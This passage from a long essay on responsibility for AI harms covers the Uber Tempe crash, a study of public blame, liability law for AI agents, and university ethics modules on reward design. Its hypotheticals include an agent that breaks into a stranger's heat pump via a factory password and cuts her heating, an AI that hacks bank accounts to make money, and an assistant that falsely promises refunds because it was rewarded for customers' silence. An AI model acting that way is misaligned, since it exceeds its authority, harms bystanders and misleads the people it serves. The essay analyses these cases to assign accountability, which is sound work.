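He thinks that engineers have such a tie to their systems, even to those that learn. They choose the training data, write the reward function, adjust the settings and decide when training is finished. Their intentions therefore shape what the system does, although they did not choose each action. After a harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where possible and change the system or the way they build such systems. They may also have to abandon that use of the technology. When a system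 does good, they can take some credit, as parents do for an admirable child.

### Why the blameless might owe more than bystanders

A sceptic can accept everything people expect of the parents but doubt that entanglement explains it. Parents have a duty to supervise their children, and they are at the table with a napkin to clean up. Engineers have the records and can change the code. Perhaps both owe more than bystanders only because it is their job and they can help.

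This explains the practical duties well, but not the apology. Suppose an engineer at another electricity company has the same skills, reads about the false refunds and offers to help repair the assistant. She could do everything useful that its designer could. But the customers would be puzzled if she apologised for what the assistant had told them, whereas they would reasonably expect an apology from the designer. Goetze's theory accounts for this difference.

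Goetze's account of how strong the tie is seems less convincing. If its strength depends on how important the role is to someone's identity, an engineer who takes pride in her work owes the customers more than a colleague who made the same decisions but cares only about his salary. The customers would not accept his indifference as a reason for him to do less. Goetze could reply that the strength depends on the importance of the role itself, but then the role's duties would explain much of what he wants entanglement to explain.

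*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), suggests a better basis. It concerns people who set an AI agent's goals and limits in advance and then let it work unsupervised, such as the head of a research group whose agent answers her email. If the agent sends a journalist unpublished results, she must answer for it by giving reasons to those affected, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. On this view, the indifferent engineer is as answerable as the proud one, because both could have examined the reward.

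How much opportunity each team member had to take precautions also helps determine who has the strongest duties. In the electricity company's project, the head of customer service, the reward engineer and whoever judged that the assistant was ready all owe customers an explanation, even if they were as careful as anyone could ask. The contract workers who compared replies had little chance to prevent the false promises, so their tie to the outcome is weak. A payroll clerk had no influence on the assistant, but on Goetze's view she might still have some reason to apologise if a customer complained to her, because she belongs to the company.

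The company can apologize on behalf of everyone involved and pay any compensation, since customers do not want a separate apology from each person. The people most closely connected to the outcome should make sure that the company does both and that its statements are accurate.

Entanglement can justify asking people who are not to blame to explain and repair an outcome, but it can't justify punishing them. Guilty people also should not be able to use it to avoid the blame they deserve. An executive who announces that he "takes full responsibility" for an accident may sound generous even though he ignored a warning. An inquiry therefore has to check what people controlled and what they should have known before treating them as blameless.

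### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, shortly before 10 p.m., an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is one of the most detailed public examinations of a death involving an AI system.

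The road was dry and had street lighting, according to the NTSB. Herzberg was about 110 metres from the nearest crosswalk, at a place where Streetsblog USA says pedestrians had crossed before. *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, in Bus & Motorcoach News, quotes the NTSB as saying that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the software's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

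According to *Blind Spot*, an account on a DeepLearning.AI website, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the woman and restarted its tracking each time, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow gently. About a second later, it alerted the operator, who grabbed the wheel.

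The braking decision probably affected how badly Herzberg was hurt. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. A rough calculation suggests that hard braking from that moment would have cut the impact speed to between 10 and 20 miles per hour, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold.

These choices had an effect similar to that of a reward function. A designer who suppresses hard braking to avoid false alarms has decided how many needless stops are as bad as one missed emergency. The table applies the control and knowledge conditions to each main decision.

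| Decision | Who made it | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make no allowance for people crossing outside crosswalks | Designers | Yes | They should have known, because people often cross that way |
| Restart tracking whenever the classification changed | Designers | Yes | They probably should have known, though this depends on what their tests showed |
| Disable emergency braking and rely on the operator | Developers and whoever approved it | Yes | They knew that safety would depend on one person's attention |
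| Disable Volvo's own automatic braking | Developers and whoever approved it | Yes, although it was incompatible with Uber's system | They knew that this removed a safeguard |
| Cut the operators in each car from two to one | Managers | Yes | They should have known that nobody would notice if the remaining operator stopped watching |
| Test on public roads without a formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff | The firm | Yes | It should have known that somebody had to look for such risks |
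| Look at a phone instead of the road | The operator | Yes over her attention, no over the software | She knew that she had to watch the road, but perhaps not what the software would miss |

The designers have the best excuse for the tracking fault, because a fault that appears only when the software repeatedly reclassifies a moving object may be hard to imagine beforehand. They have almost no excuse for failing to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, since anyone who has driven in a city has seen people cross elsewhere. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the board its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that the designers were able to fix the problem, but not that they should have found each fault in advance, because they wrote the new software knowing how she had died.

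The managers' decisions are easier to judge. Fortune says that Uber had cut back to one operator less than five months earlier, while its competitor Cruise used two. Psychologists had known for decades that people who watch a machine that nearly always works eventually lose focus. The managers were thus relying on human attention as the last safeguard while removing the colleague who might have helped to maintain it. Ordinary cars also have one driver, but that driver has to keep steering, which makes it harder to stop paying attention.

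The firm's failure explains why so many individual mistakes went uncorrected. A safety team might have asked what would happen if the software missed a pedestrian while the operator was looking away. Perhaps no single employee considered both possibilities together, which would partly excuse the employees but not the company.

The operator meets both conditions for her own conduct. An attentive driver who took a second and a half to react could have stopped from 40 miles per hour in about 50 metres, a distance the car covered in under three seconds. The NTSB gave the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of such tests and Herzberg's decision to cross there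 while impaired by drugs. The board's job is to find causes and prevent further accidents, so its findings do not settle who was to blame.

There was no responsibility gap in the 2018 Uber self-driving car crash in Tempe. Software made the final errors, but several people had made decisions that they controlled and whose dangers they knew or should have known. It was still hard to divide responsibility among them, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands.

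### The person nearest the crash

Prosecutors charged the operator but no designer or manager. In March 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In the automated system, however, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

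Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits the Tempe crash. It mainly concerns people who are blamed although they lacked control, whereas the operator could have kept her eyes on the road. She was holding the phone, and she pleaded guilty. But she had no say over the software, the brakes or the number of people in the car, and the alert came about a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Even if she deserved blame, she should not bear all of it.

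Prosecutors also had practical reasons to charge only the operator. A camera had filmed her looking down, whereas a case against a manager would have required evidence of who made which decisions and what risks they understood. Such a case is harder to bring when a company does not record its decisions. Operators at such a company therefore have a reason to ask, before they accept the job, what the system cannot do and who will be held responsible if it fails.

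### Whom the public blames

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examines how ordinary people assign blame. British and American participants, recruited online, read about a user who asks a powerful AI system to "generate money quickly". The system works out for itself that the best way is to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants then rated the blame each party deserved on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the scores did not have to add up to 100.

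In the first experiment, 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 and Brown 45. Later experiments changed one or more parts of the story for new groups of participants:

| Story | User's blame | AI's blame | Developer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| User orders the AI to hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
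| User asks for money, the AI chooses to hack, and the developer had skipped adequate safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite knowing it could help attack banks | 88 | 49 | 78 |

Participants blamed Brown much more when he ordered the crime, but it made almost no difference whether the AI chose only the means or the goal as well. They also blamed Brown more than the AI for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, Brown's blame rating was 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made that choice.

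Adding the developer to the story lowered Brown's score from 50 to 36, while the AI's score did not change significantly. Participants blamed Brown less even though the new story also said he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which should have made him look worse. The result is only just statistically significant, and it compares separate groups who read slightly different stories. Still, it suggests that people blame a user less when they hear what the developer failed to do. Operators may therefore become moral crumple zones partly because the public learns about their mistakes first.

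Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts independently. But Matthias claimed that nobody in such cases *deserves* blame, and a survey can show only that people assign it. The participants also gave plenty of blame to the AI, which Goetze and many other philosophers think cannot deserve any. Some participants may have meant only that the AI caused the loss. The wording of the story may also have encouraged them to blame the AI, which "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously".

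Another experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Brown's request was the same as before, but the blame assigned to him fell to 28. The number of parts in an AI system cannot affect what Brown deserves for asking it to make money, so this result is another reason for caution. Opinion about real cases is probably just as easy to sway. This matters in court, because jurors bring the same intuitions to questions of cause and fault, and a lawyer can try to protect a client by describing everyone else's part in as much detail as possible.

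## What the law asks of developers

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without deciding whether anyone deserves moral blame. What the injured person has to prove depends on the kind of claim.

A software firm sells an AI agent that controls electrical devices over the internet. A town's electricity company buys it and tells it to cut the town's electricity use as much as possible between 5 and 8 p.m. The company has in mind customers who have agreed to let it adjust their heating, but it leaves that limit out of the goal. The agent discovers that many heat pumps still have their factory password. On a freezing night it logs in to one belonging to Rosa, who buys her electricity from another company, and switches it off. She goes to hospital with hypothermia, and a burst pipe floods her flat and the bakery downstairs.

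### What Rosa has to prove

Civil claims against AI companies would most likely be based on negligence, according to The Indian Express. Rosa would have to show that the electricity company or the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and that this failure caused her injuries.

American judges sometimes decide what was reasonable using a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A defendant was careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that limiting the agent to customers' devices would have cost $5,000, and that without the limit there was a 2 per cent chance each winter of a $1 million accident. The expected loss is $20,000, so leaving out the limit was careless. Both defendants will reply that nobody could have foreseen an agent trying passwords, but The Indian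 Express notes that this becomes harder to argue as such incidents become more frequent.

A product liability claim concerns the product more than the conduct of its makers. The Lyon Firm's *Who Is Legally Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake?*, a guide from lawyers who represent claimants, lists three kinds of defect: an unsafe design, a departure from the intended design, and a failure to warn people when the agent is likely to fail. A badly stated objective is most naturally a design defect, because every copy of the system has it. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to classify. The CoinRun agent departed from what its makers intended, as a badly manufactured product does, but every copy would have done the same.

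In Rosa's case the customer wrote the goal, so the developer will say that its agent worked properly. Rosa can answer that customers predictably state goals badly, and that a safer agent would have asked for a list of permitted devices before acting on any. Many American courts expect claimants to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which raises many of the same questions as reasonable care.

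Full strict liability requires neither carelessness nor a defect. Courts have traditionally reserved it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and Rosa would struggle to persuade a court that managing heat pumps is similarly dangerous.

| Claim | What Rosa must prove | Whether careful work is a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused her a foreseeable harm | Yes |
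| Product liability | A defect that caused her harm | Not by itself, though American courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonable |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | That the activity counts as unusually dangerous and caused her harm | No |

Some critics think that AI systems are too unpredictable and opaque for these rules. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, replies that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people assume. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he favours targeted refinements to the law over an overhaul. Rosa's case partly supports him, because a court can easily understand a missing list of devices. Her case would be harder if the fault lay in a reward function that the developer used in training but never published.

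### California's bar on blaming the machine

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which began as bill AB 316, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

Lawmakers had a problem much like Matthias's in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warns in its analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness to systems that learn.

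The law deals with only part of this problem. Defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was at fault. The electricity company could not defend itself by saying that the agent chose to use the passwords, but it could argue that nobody had reason to expect this, or that the heat pump's manufacturer should not have given every unit the same password. If a court accepted the first argument, Rosa's negligence claim would fail.

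Other law already supports the same conclusion. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline to what the chatbot had said. The same argument would probably have failed for the electricity company whose assistant falsely promised refunds. AB 316 may therefore change few results, but it saves claimants from having to rebut this defence in each case.

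It also leaves open how several defendants should share the cost. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that a single harm can involve a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

### European liability for defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, expressly counts software as a product. A claimant must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release.

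The directive also makes complicated products easier to challenge. If Rosa presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its tests. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if Rosa shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

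A developer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is stricter than the knowledge condition for blame, which concerns what a particular team should have known. A small firm might be excused morally for missing an obscure research result, but it could still be liable if the result was enough to reveal the defect. Knowledge that emerges after release can also count, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for instance by supplying updates.

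The developer might have to pay for harm caused by a goal that its customer wrote. The directive makes manufacturers liable, along with others such as importers, and it treats anyone who substantially modifies a product as a manufacturer. Typing a goal into an agent is arguably ordinary use, so the electricity company may not count as a manufacturer. If the agent was defective, the company's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes Rosa. She could still sue the company for negligence under national law.

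The directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons. This includes death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Rosa could claim for her treatment and her flat, but the baker could not claim for an oven he uses only for work. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not have used these rules against OpenAI.

The rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). AI developers update their systems often, so this exception could matter a great deal.

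Member states had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so a claimant like Rosa would be in a weaker position in a country that missed the deadline.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In some circumstances, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Rosa's negligence claim against the electricity company would therefore depend on ordinary national rules.

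### When no human meant to break in

The agent also accessed Rosa's heat pump without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, points out that an agent may exceed its authority without malice, simply by pursuing its assigned goal. Nobody at the electricity company intended this access, and a prosecutor cannot charge the agent.

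*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could use the Act's clause on reckless damage against a company that disables a model's safeguards and runs it with a connection to outside networks. But the clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to show that the access was intentional.

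Cohen and colleagues rely on two precedents. In United States v. Morris, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across a network and caused damage without further direction from him. In Bowen v. Porsche, a court allowed a claim over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. But in both cases, someone had deliberately sent software to other people's machines. The electricity company deliberately started its agent but did not send it to Rosa's heat pump. A prosecutor would have to argue that starting the agent was enough, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

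On 5 August 2026, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had broken the Act by covertly accessing customers' accounts. The ruling offers only limited help because, as The Indian Express notes, those agents were acting for human users.

A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to its published technical report, its slower development and the model it held back. As Dickinson Wright notes, computer-crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

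Cohen and colleagues advise companies to keep a record of each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a documented analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. The same record can hurt a company that saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway, so some companies may prefer not to keep one. But a company without records will struggle to show that it was careful.

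### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to deal with this problem. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the computer-crime Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to add reasonable safeguards to an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

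Under the bill, a developer's liability would depend on which safeguards it left out, not on who intended the intrusion. The maker of the heat pump agent could be liable if it had reason to know that its product could get past passwords and did nothing about it. The test for operators is less clear, because an agent is not reckless in the usual legal sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley has written that users should be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which suggests that the user must be the one who is reckless.

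Hawley argues that developers who expect to pay for the damage will take more care in training. Murphy wants the heads of large AI companies to face prison if they do not develop AI responsibly. Compensation is easier to defend than prison, because a manager can have reason to know about a danger without having thought of it, and on Zimmerman's view such a manager may not be to blame. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the electricity company's disconnection system, which harms people through powers the company already has.

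Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators have introduced the bill. It had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright described it as a proposal, and it faces the same January 2027 deadline as Grassley's whistleblower bill. Other lawmakers have proposed broader changes. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. A House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Grande's (2026) *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

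### Suing over the objective itself

Some claimants argue that a product harmed them by working as its makers intended. Families have sued social media companies, alleging that the companies designed their services to keep young people using them as long as possible.

Claims about design matter in the United States because a law called Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Claimants who challenge a service's design try to avoid that protection by blaming the company's own choices. Companies reply that choosing what to show people is part of publishing.

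Chatbot makers face similar claims. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbots heavily. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go forward. The ruling meant that a court could treat the chatbot as a product for those claims, but it did not find the chatbot defective. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, Dickinson Wright reports. The attorney general wants the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in the state and from giving it false human attributes.

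If a company answers that people use its product because they enjoy it, it is treating their behaviour as proof of what they want, which is the assumption Gabriel criticises. Long hours of use also do not prove that the company sought them at users' expense. The best evidence of that would be internal records of what the team measured and rewarded, and of what it did when it learned that users were coming to harm.

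### Who pays under the contract

Developers can also try to shift liability to their customers. Kim (2026) expects that, for now, the most common way of regulating AI will be terms of service that companies write on their own. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such explicit terms may not be typical. The law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed contracts for several agent platforms and found mostly standard disclaimers (*What Are Agentic AI Systems?*).

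A clause like this would not bind Rosa, who never signed it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, contracts between businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators", and courts may question a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent. The EU directive forbids contracts that limit an injured person's rights under it. The clause mainly determines whether the electricity company can recover its losses from the developer.

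A customer can reasonably be expected to bear the cost of a goal it wrote badly, but it is less reasonable to make it pay for a flawed reward function it never saw, because only the developer can correct that flaw. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a customer might still argue that the vendor failed to warn it about foreseeable risks of letting an agent act alone. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for those warnings before it signs.

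### Liability without fault and fault without liability

EU law can make a firm pay compensation for a defective agent even if the team tested it with reasonable care. The money does not give Rosa the explanation that Goetze thinks the makers owe her, and a firm may settle a claim without admitting or explaining anything.

The engineer who was at fault may face no claim. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, and claimants prefer to sue the firm because it has more money. The EU directive makes companies and others in the supply chain liable, not the employee who wrote the objective. Her employer might still dismiss her.

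Liability also depends on luck. Suppose engineers at two companies skip the list of permitted devices because they want to go home early. One company's agent switches off Rosa's heating, while the other's never comes across a heat pump with a factory password. Only the first company has to pay, although the engineers were equally careless. The second engineer still ought to add the list the next morning.

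## How embedded ethics courses teach these responsibilities

Most engineers first write an objective for a learning system in a course on machine learning or reinforcement learning. Some universities now teach the ethics of that work in the same courses. In embedded ethics, a philosopher usually joins a technical course for a class or two and raises an ethical question about what the students are learning to build.

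### The Harvard model

Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist, and Alison Simmons, a philosopher, founded Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme in 2017. According to the programme's own account, *Embedded EthiCS*, each participating course gets a teaching assistant who is an advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy. The assistant works with the professor to choose an ethical issue that arises from the technical material, then leads one or two classes on it and designs an assignment. For example, students in a programming languages course had just learned to verify that a program meets its technical specification, so in their ethics module they considered what an ethical specification would contain.

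One assistant can handle three or four courses a term. The professor typically spends about three hours on the module, including attending the class. The programme recommends that the assignment count towards the course grade, even if only slightly, because students otherwise treat the module as optional.

Harvard already had two elective courses that combined ethics with computer science. Their teachers noticed that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it once absorbed in a design task. The teachers concluded that students should practise ethical reasoning during technical work, in many courses, until it becomes a habit. A separate course can also lead students to think that ethics comes after the real work. The electricity company's engineer, who rewarded her assistant for customers' silence, needed to ask how that reward might fail when she was writing it, and a moral philosophy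 course two years earlier might not have helped her remember to do so.

Modules are also quicker to introduce. In the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated*, the programme's director, Matthew Kopec, says a university can add them without hiring faculty or approving a new course. By November 2025, Harvard's computer scientists wanted more modules than the programme could supply.

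The main argument for a separate course is that it gives ethics more time. A single class session cannot cover both a theory of justice and the law of negligence, and a visiting philosopher may never see the students again. A university can offer both separate and embedded ethics teaching, but many require neither. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites a review of 250 computing programmes in which 33 per cent required a separate ethics course. Another study, which also counted embedded teaching, found that 55 per cent required some ethics. The studies used different measures, so the difference between these figures does not show how common embedded teaching is.

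### A fare for three groups of riders

Donohue's *Reward functions and Ethical Implications* describes a module taught in autumn 2022 in CS 184, Harvard's reinforcement learning course. Its main lesson was that choosing a reward function always involves values, because different rewards benefit different people. The class considered a hypothetical ride-share company that set its fares by reinforcement learning, which no real ride-share company did at the time. Students read about pricing algorithms that charged more in non-white areas, and about a ruling that Uber did not have to provide wheelchair-accessible vehicles in every city.

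Students also read the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle holds that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least well-off as much as possible. This principle resembles the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the best worst-case result. For the assignment, each student picked one concept and explained in five to seven sentences whether it belonged in a just utility function, and whether the least well-off would do better under a different one.

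As an invented example, suppose the company can charge $8, $12 or $16 for the same ride. Higher fares attract more drivers, so the wait is 15 minutes at $8, 10 at $12 and 5 at $16. Business travellers value the ride at $50 and would pay $2 to avoid each minute of waiting. Commuters value it at $26 and a minute at 60 cents, while night-shift cleaners value it at $18 and a minute at 20 cents. A rider's benefit is the value of the ride minus the fare and the cost of waiting, so a cleaner who pays $8 gains 18 − 8 − 15 × 0.20 = $7. The three groups are the same size, and everyone takes the ride at every fare.

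| Fare | Business traveller | Commuter | Cleaner | Total | Smallest benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $12 | $9 | $7 | $28 | $7 |
| $12 | $18 | $8 | $4 | $30 | $4 |
| $16 | $24 | $7 | $1 | $32 | $1 |

Rewarding the total benefit leads to a fare of $16, while rewarding the smallest benefit leads to $8. A good learning algorithm would find whichever fare the reward favours, so better optimisation cannot help the company decide which fare it should aim for. A student who chose waiting time for the assignment could point out that rewarding short waits alone would also lead to $16, a fare that leaves the cleaners with almost nothing. A just reward that includes waiting time must therefore include the fare as well.

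Someone who favours the highest total can reply that raising the fare from $8 to $16 gives a business traveller $12 more and costs the other two only $8 between them. But a dollar probably matters more to a cleaner than to a business traveller. If each dollar of a cleaner's benefit counts double, the totals become 35, 34 and 33, and the $8 fare is best under both rules. Part of the disagreement between the two rules therefore comes from measuring benefits in money.

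Maximin cannot choose between the fares if the class adds wheelchair users, whom none of the company's cars can carry. Their benefit is zero at every fare, so the smallest benefit is always zero. To help them, the company would have to let the system send accessible cars. Donohue found that the discussion became too abstract unless she specified the system's states (what it can observe) and actions (what it can do). The actions matter here because no reward can produce a result that none of them would bring about.

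Students also have to decide who counts as worst off. Donohue's questions distinguish the people the system would leave worst off from those who are least well-off in society. The cleaners are probably in both groups, but a business traveller who hates waiting could be the person who gains least from a cheap, slow service without being poor. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, so students need another argument to apply it to one company's fares.

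The course page for Harvard's *CS/Stat 184(0)* lists a later version of the class, scheduled for 6 November 2024, with one or two assessed questions. In Harvard's slides, *Designing Reward Functions*, students compare rewards based on the company's income, drivers' hourly pay, the number of rides and the shortest total distance. They discuss whose interests each one favours and whose it ignores, then write and defend their own.

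A final example adds up the company's earnings, the drivers' earnings and the number of rides per hour with equal weights, so one more ride counts as much as one more dollar. The slides then include the question "How might this have happened?" and one about how students could prevent it in their own algorithm, but none about who should be held accountable for it.

### From causing harm to allowing it

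Entwistle's *Moral Responsibility and Social Networks* describes a spring 2023 module for CS 51, an introductory programming course. The class starts with the principle that people are responsible for a bad outcome if and only if they caused it, then revises the principle as new cases reveal its faults.

In one case, Alice sells rat poison in her general store to Zebulon, who feeds it to his neighbour's dog the next day. When the class voted on who was responsible for the dog's death, most students named only Zebulon, but after discussion more thought Alice might be complicit. Entwistle uses the case to argue that the causal principle cannot make Alice responsible, but this is true only if "caused" means "directly caused". Under the legal test that Porter and colleagues use, Alice's sale was also a cause, so the principle would wrongly make her responsible even if she suspected nothing. On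 either reading, the class has to ask what Alice could foresee. If Zebulon had complained about the dog's barking as he paid, most people would judge her more harshly.

Under the revised principle, people are also responsible for acting in ways that foreseeably lead others to cause harm. Students apply it to a Facebook tool that let advertisers hide housing ads from people because of their race, gender or religion. The advertisers chose to discriminate, but they did so with a tool that Facebook's programmers had built.

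A further revision adds responsibility for allowing others to do something that foreseeably leads to harm. Students apply it to vaccine misinformation by discussing whether Facebook was partly responsible if Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s posts in 2021 led fewer people to get vaccinated. This version is too broad, because every user who saw a misleading post and did not report it also allowed it to spread. A better version would cover only people who had both the power and a duty to stop the harm, such as a duty that comes with their role.

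The class then considers what engineers should foresee, using the example of a hiring tool that Amazon was developing in 2015. The tool ranked software engineers' CVs and favoured white men because of its training data. Students discuss how far Amazon's employees should have expected the bias against women. One way to answer is to consider what the employees could have checked, such as whether most of the CVs came from men. If most did, the employees could have predicted that the system might treat signs of being male as signs of ability, even if nobody could have guessed which words it would mark down.

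Students end the module by writing an essay of 300 to 400 words on what a software engineer should do if she can reasonably foresee that a design choice will lead to harm. Each student then restates the main claim of each of three classmates' essays before grading it. Lattman took the class and found the question too easy, according to *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, Lattman's article in Harvard's student newspaper. Lattman answered, as any decent person would, that the engineer should not make that choice. The module had not explained how to foresee harm, or what to do when a manager insists on a harmful design.

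The question leaves out much of the difficulty, because the engineer already foresees the harm and the question includes nobody who wants her to go ahead. Students invent their own scenarios, so an ambitious student could add a stubborn manager, but the question doesn't require it. A harder version would give everyone the same facts, such as those of the disconnection engineer, who has evidence about four households and whose manager wants to launch next month. Entwistle also recommends spending less time on blame and more on practising foresight.

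### Tracing a harm back to its causes

*Moral and Professional Responsibility in Computing* describes a module that Goetze taught in autumn 2022 in CS 290A, a seminar for new doctoral students, some of whom work on theory far from any product. Before the class, students read Nissenbaum on the barriers to accountability and apply her arguments to a recent scandal. In class, they receive an incomplete chain of events that leads from machine learning theory through computer vision to a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian. They add anyone who is missing, then discuss who is responsible for the death and who has a duty to prevent such deaths.

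Suppose a theorist proves that a type of network can learn to recognise shapes. A vision researcher uses it to build a pedestrian detector, which she tests only in daylight. A car company relies on the detector at night, and a pedestrian is killed. The theorist is a remote cause of the death but had no control over the car and no reason to foresee the accident. The researcher has a good excuse if she clearly stated in her paper that she had tested only in daylight, but a poor one if she claimed that the detector worked in all conditions. The company's engineers have the weakest excuse, because they could have tested the detector at night. Students might also consider the responsibility of the manager who approved the drive and the regulator who permitted it.

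Harvard's *Moral and professional responsibility in computing*, a lesson plan for the same class, describes forward-looking responsibilities as duties to make amends, whereas Goetze's description of the exercise concerns duties to prevent harm. The difference matters for the theorist, who has little reason to apologise to the pedestrian's family but may have a duty to state the assumptions behind her theorem so that others do not misuse it. According to the lesson plan, the class aims more to make students think about whether they have such duties than to convince them of any particular one. This is a fair way to teach a disputed subject, although some students may conclude that they have no such duties.

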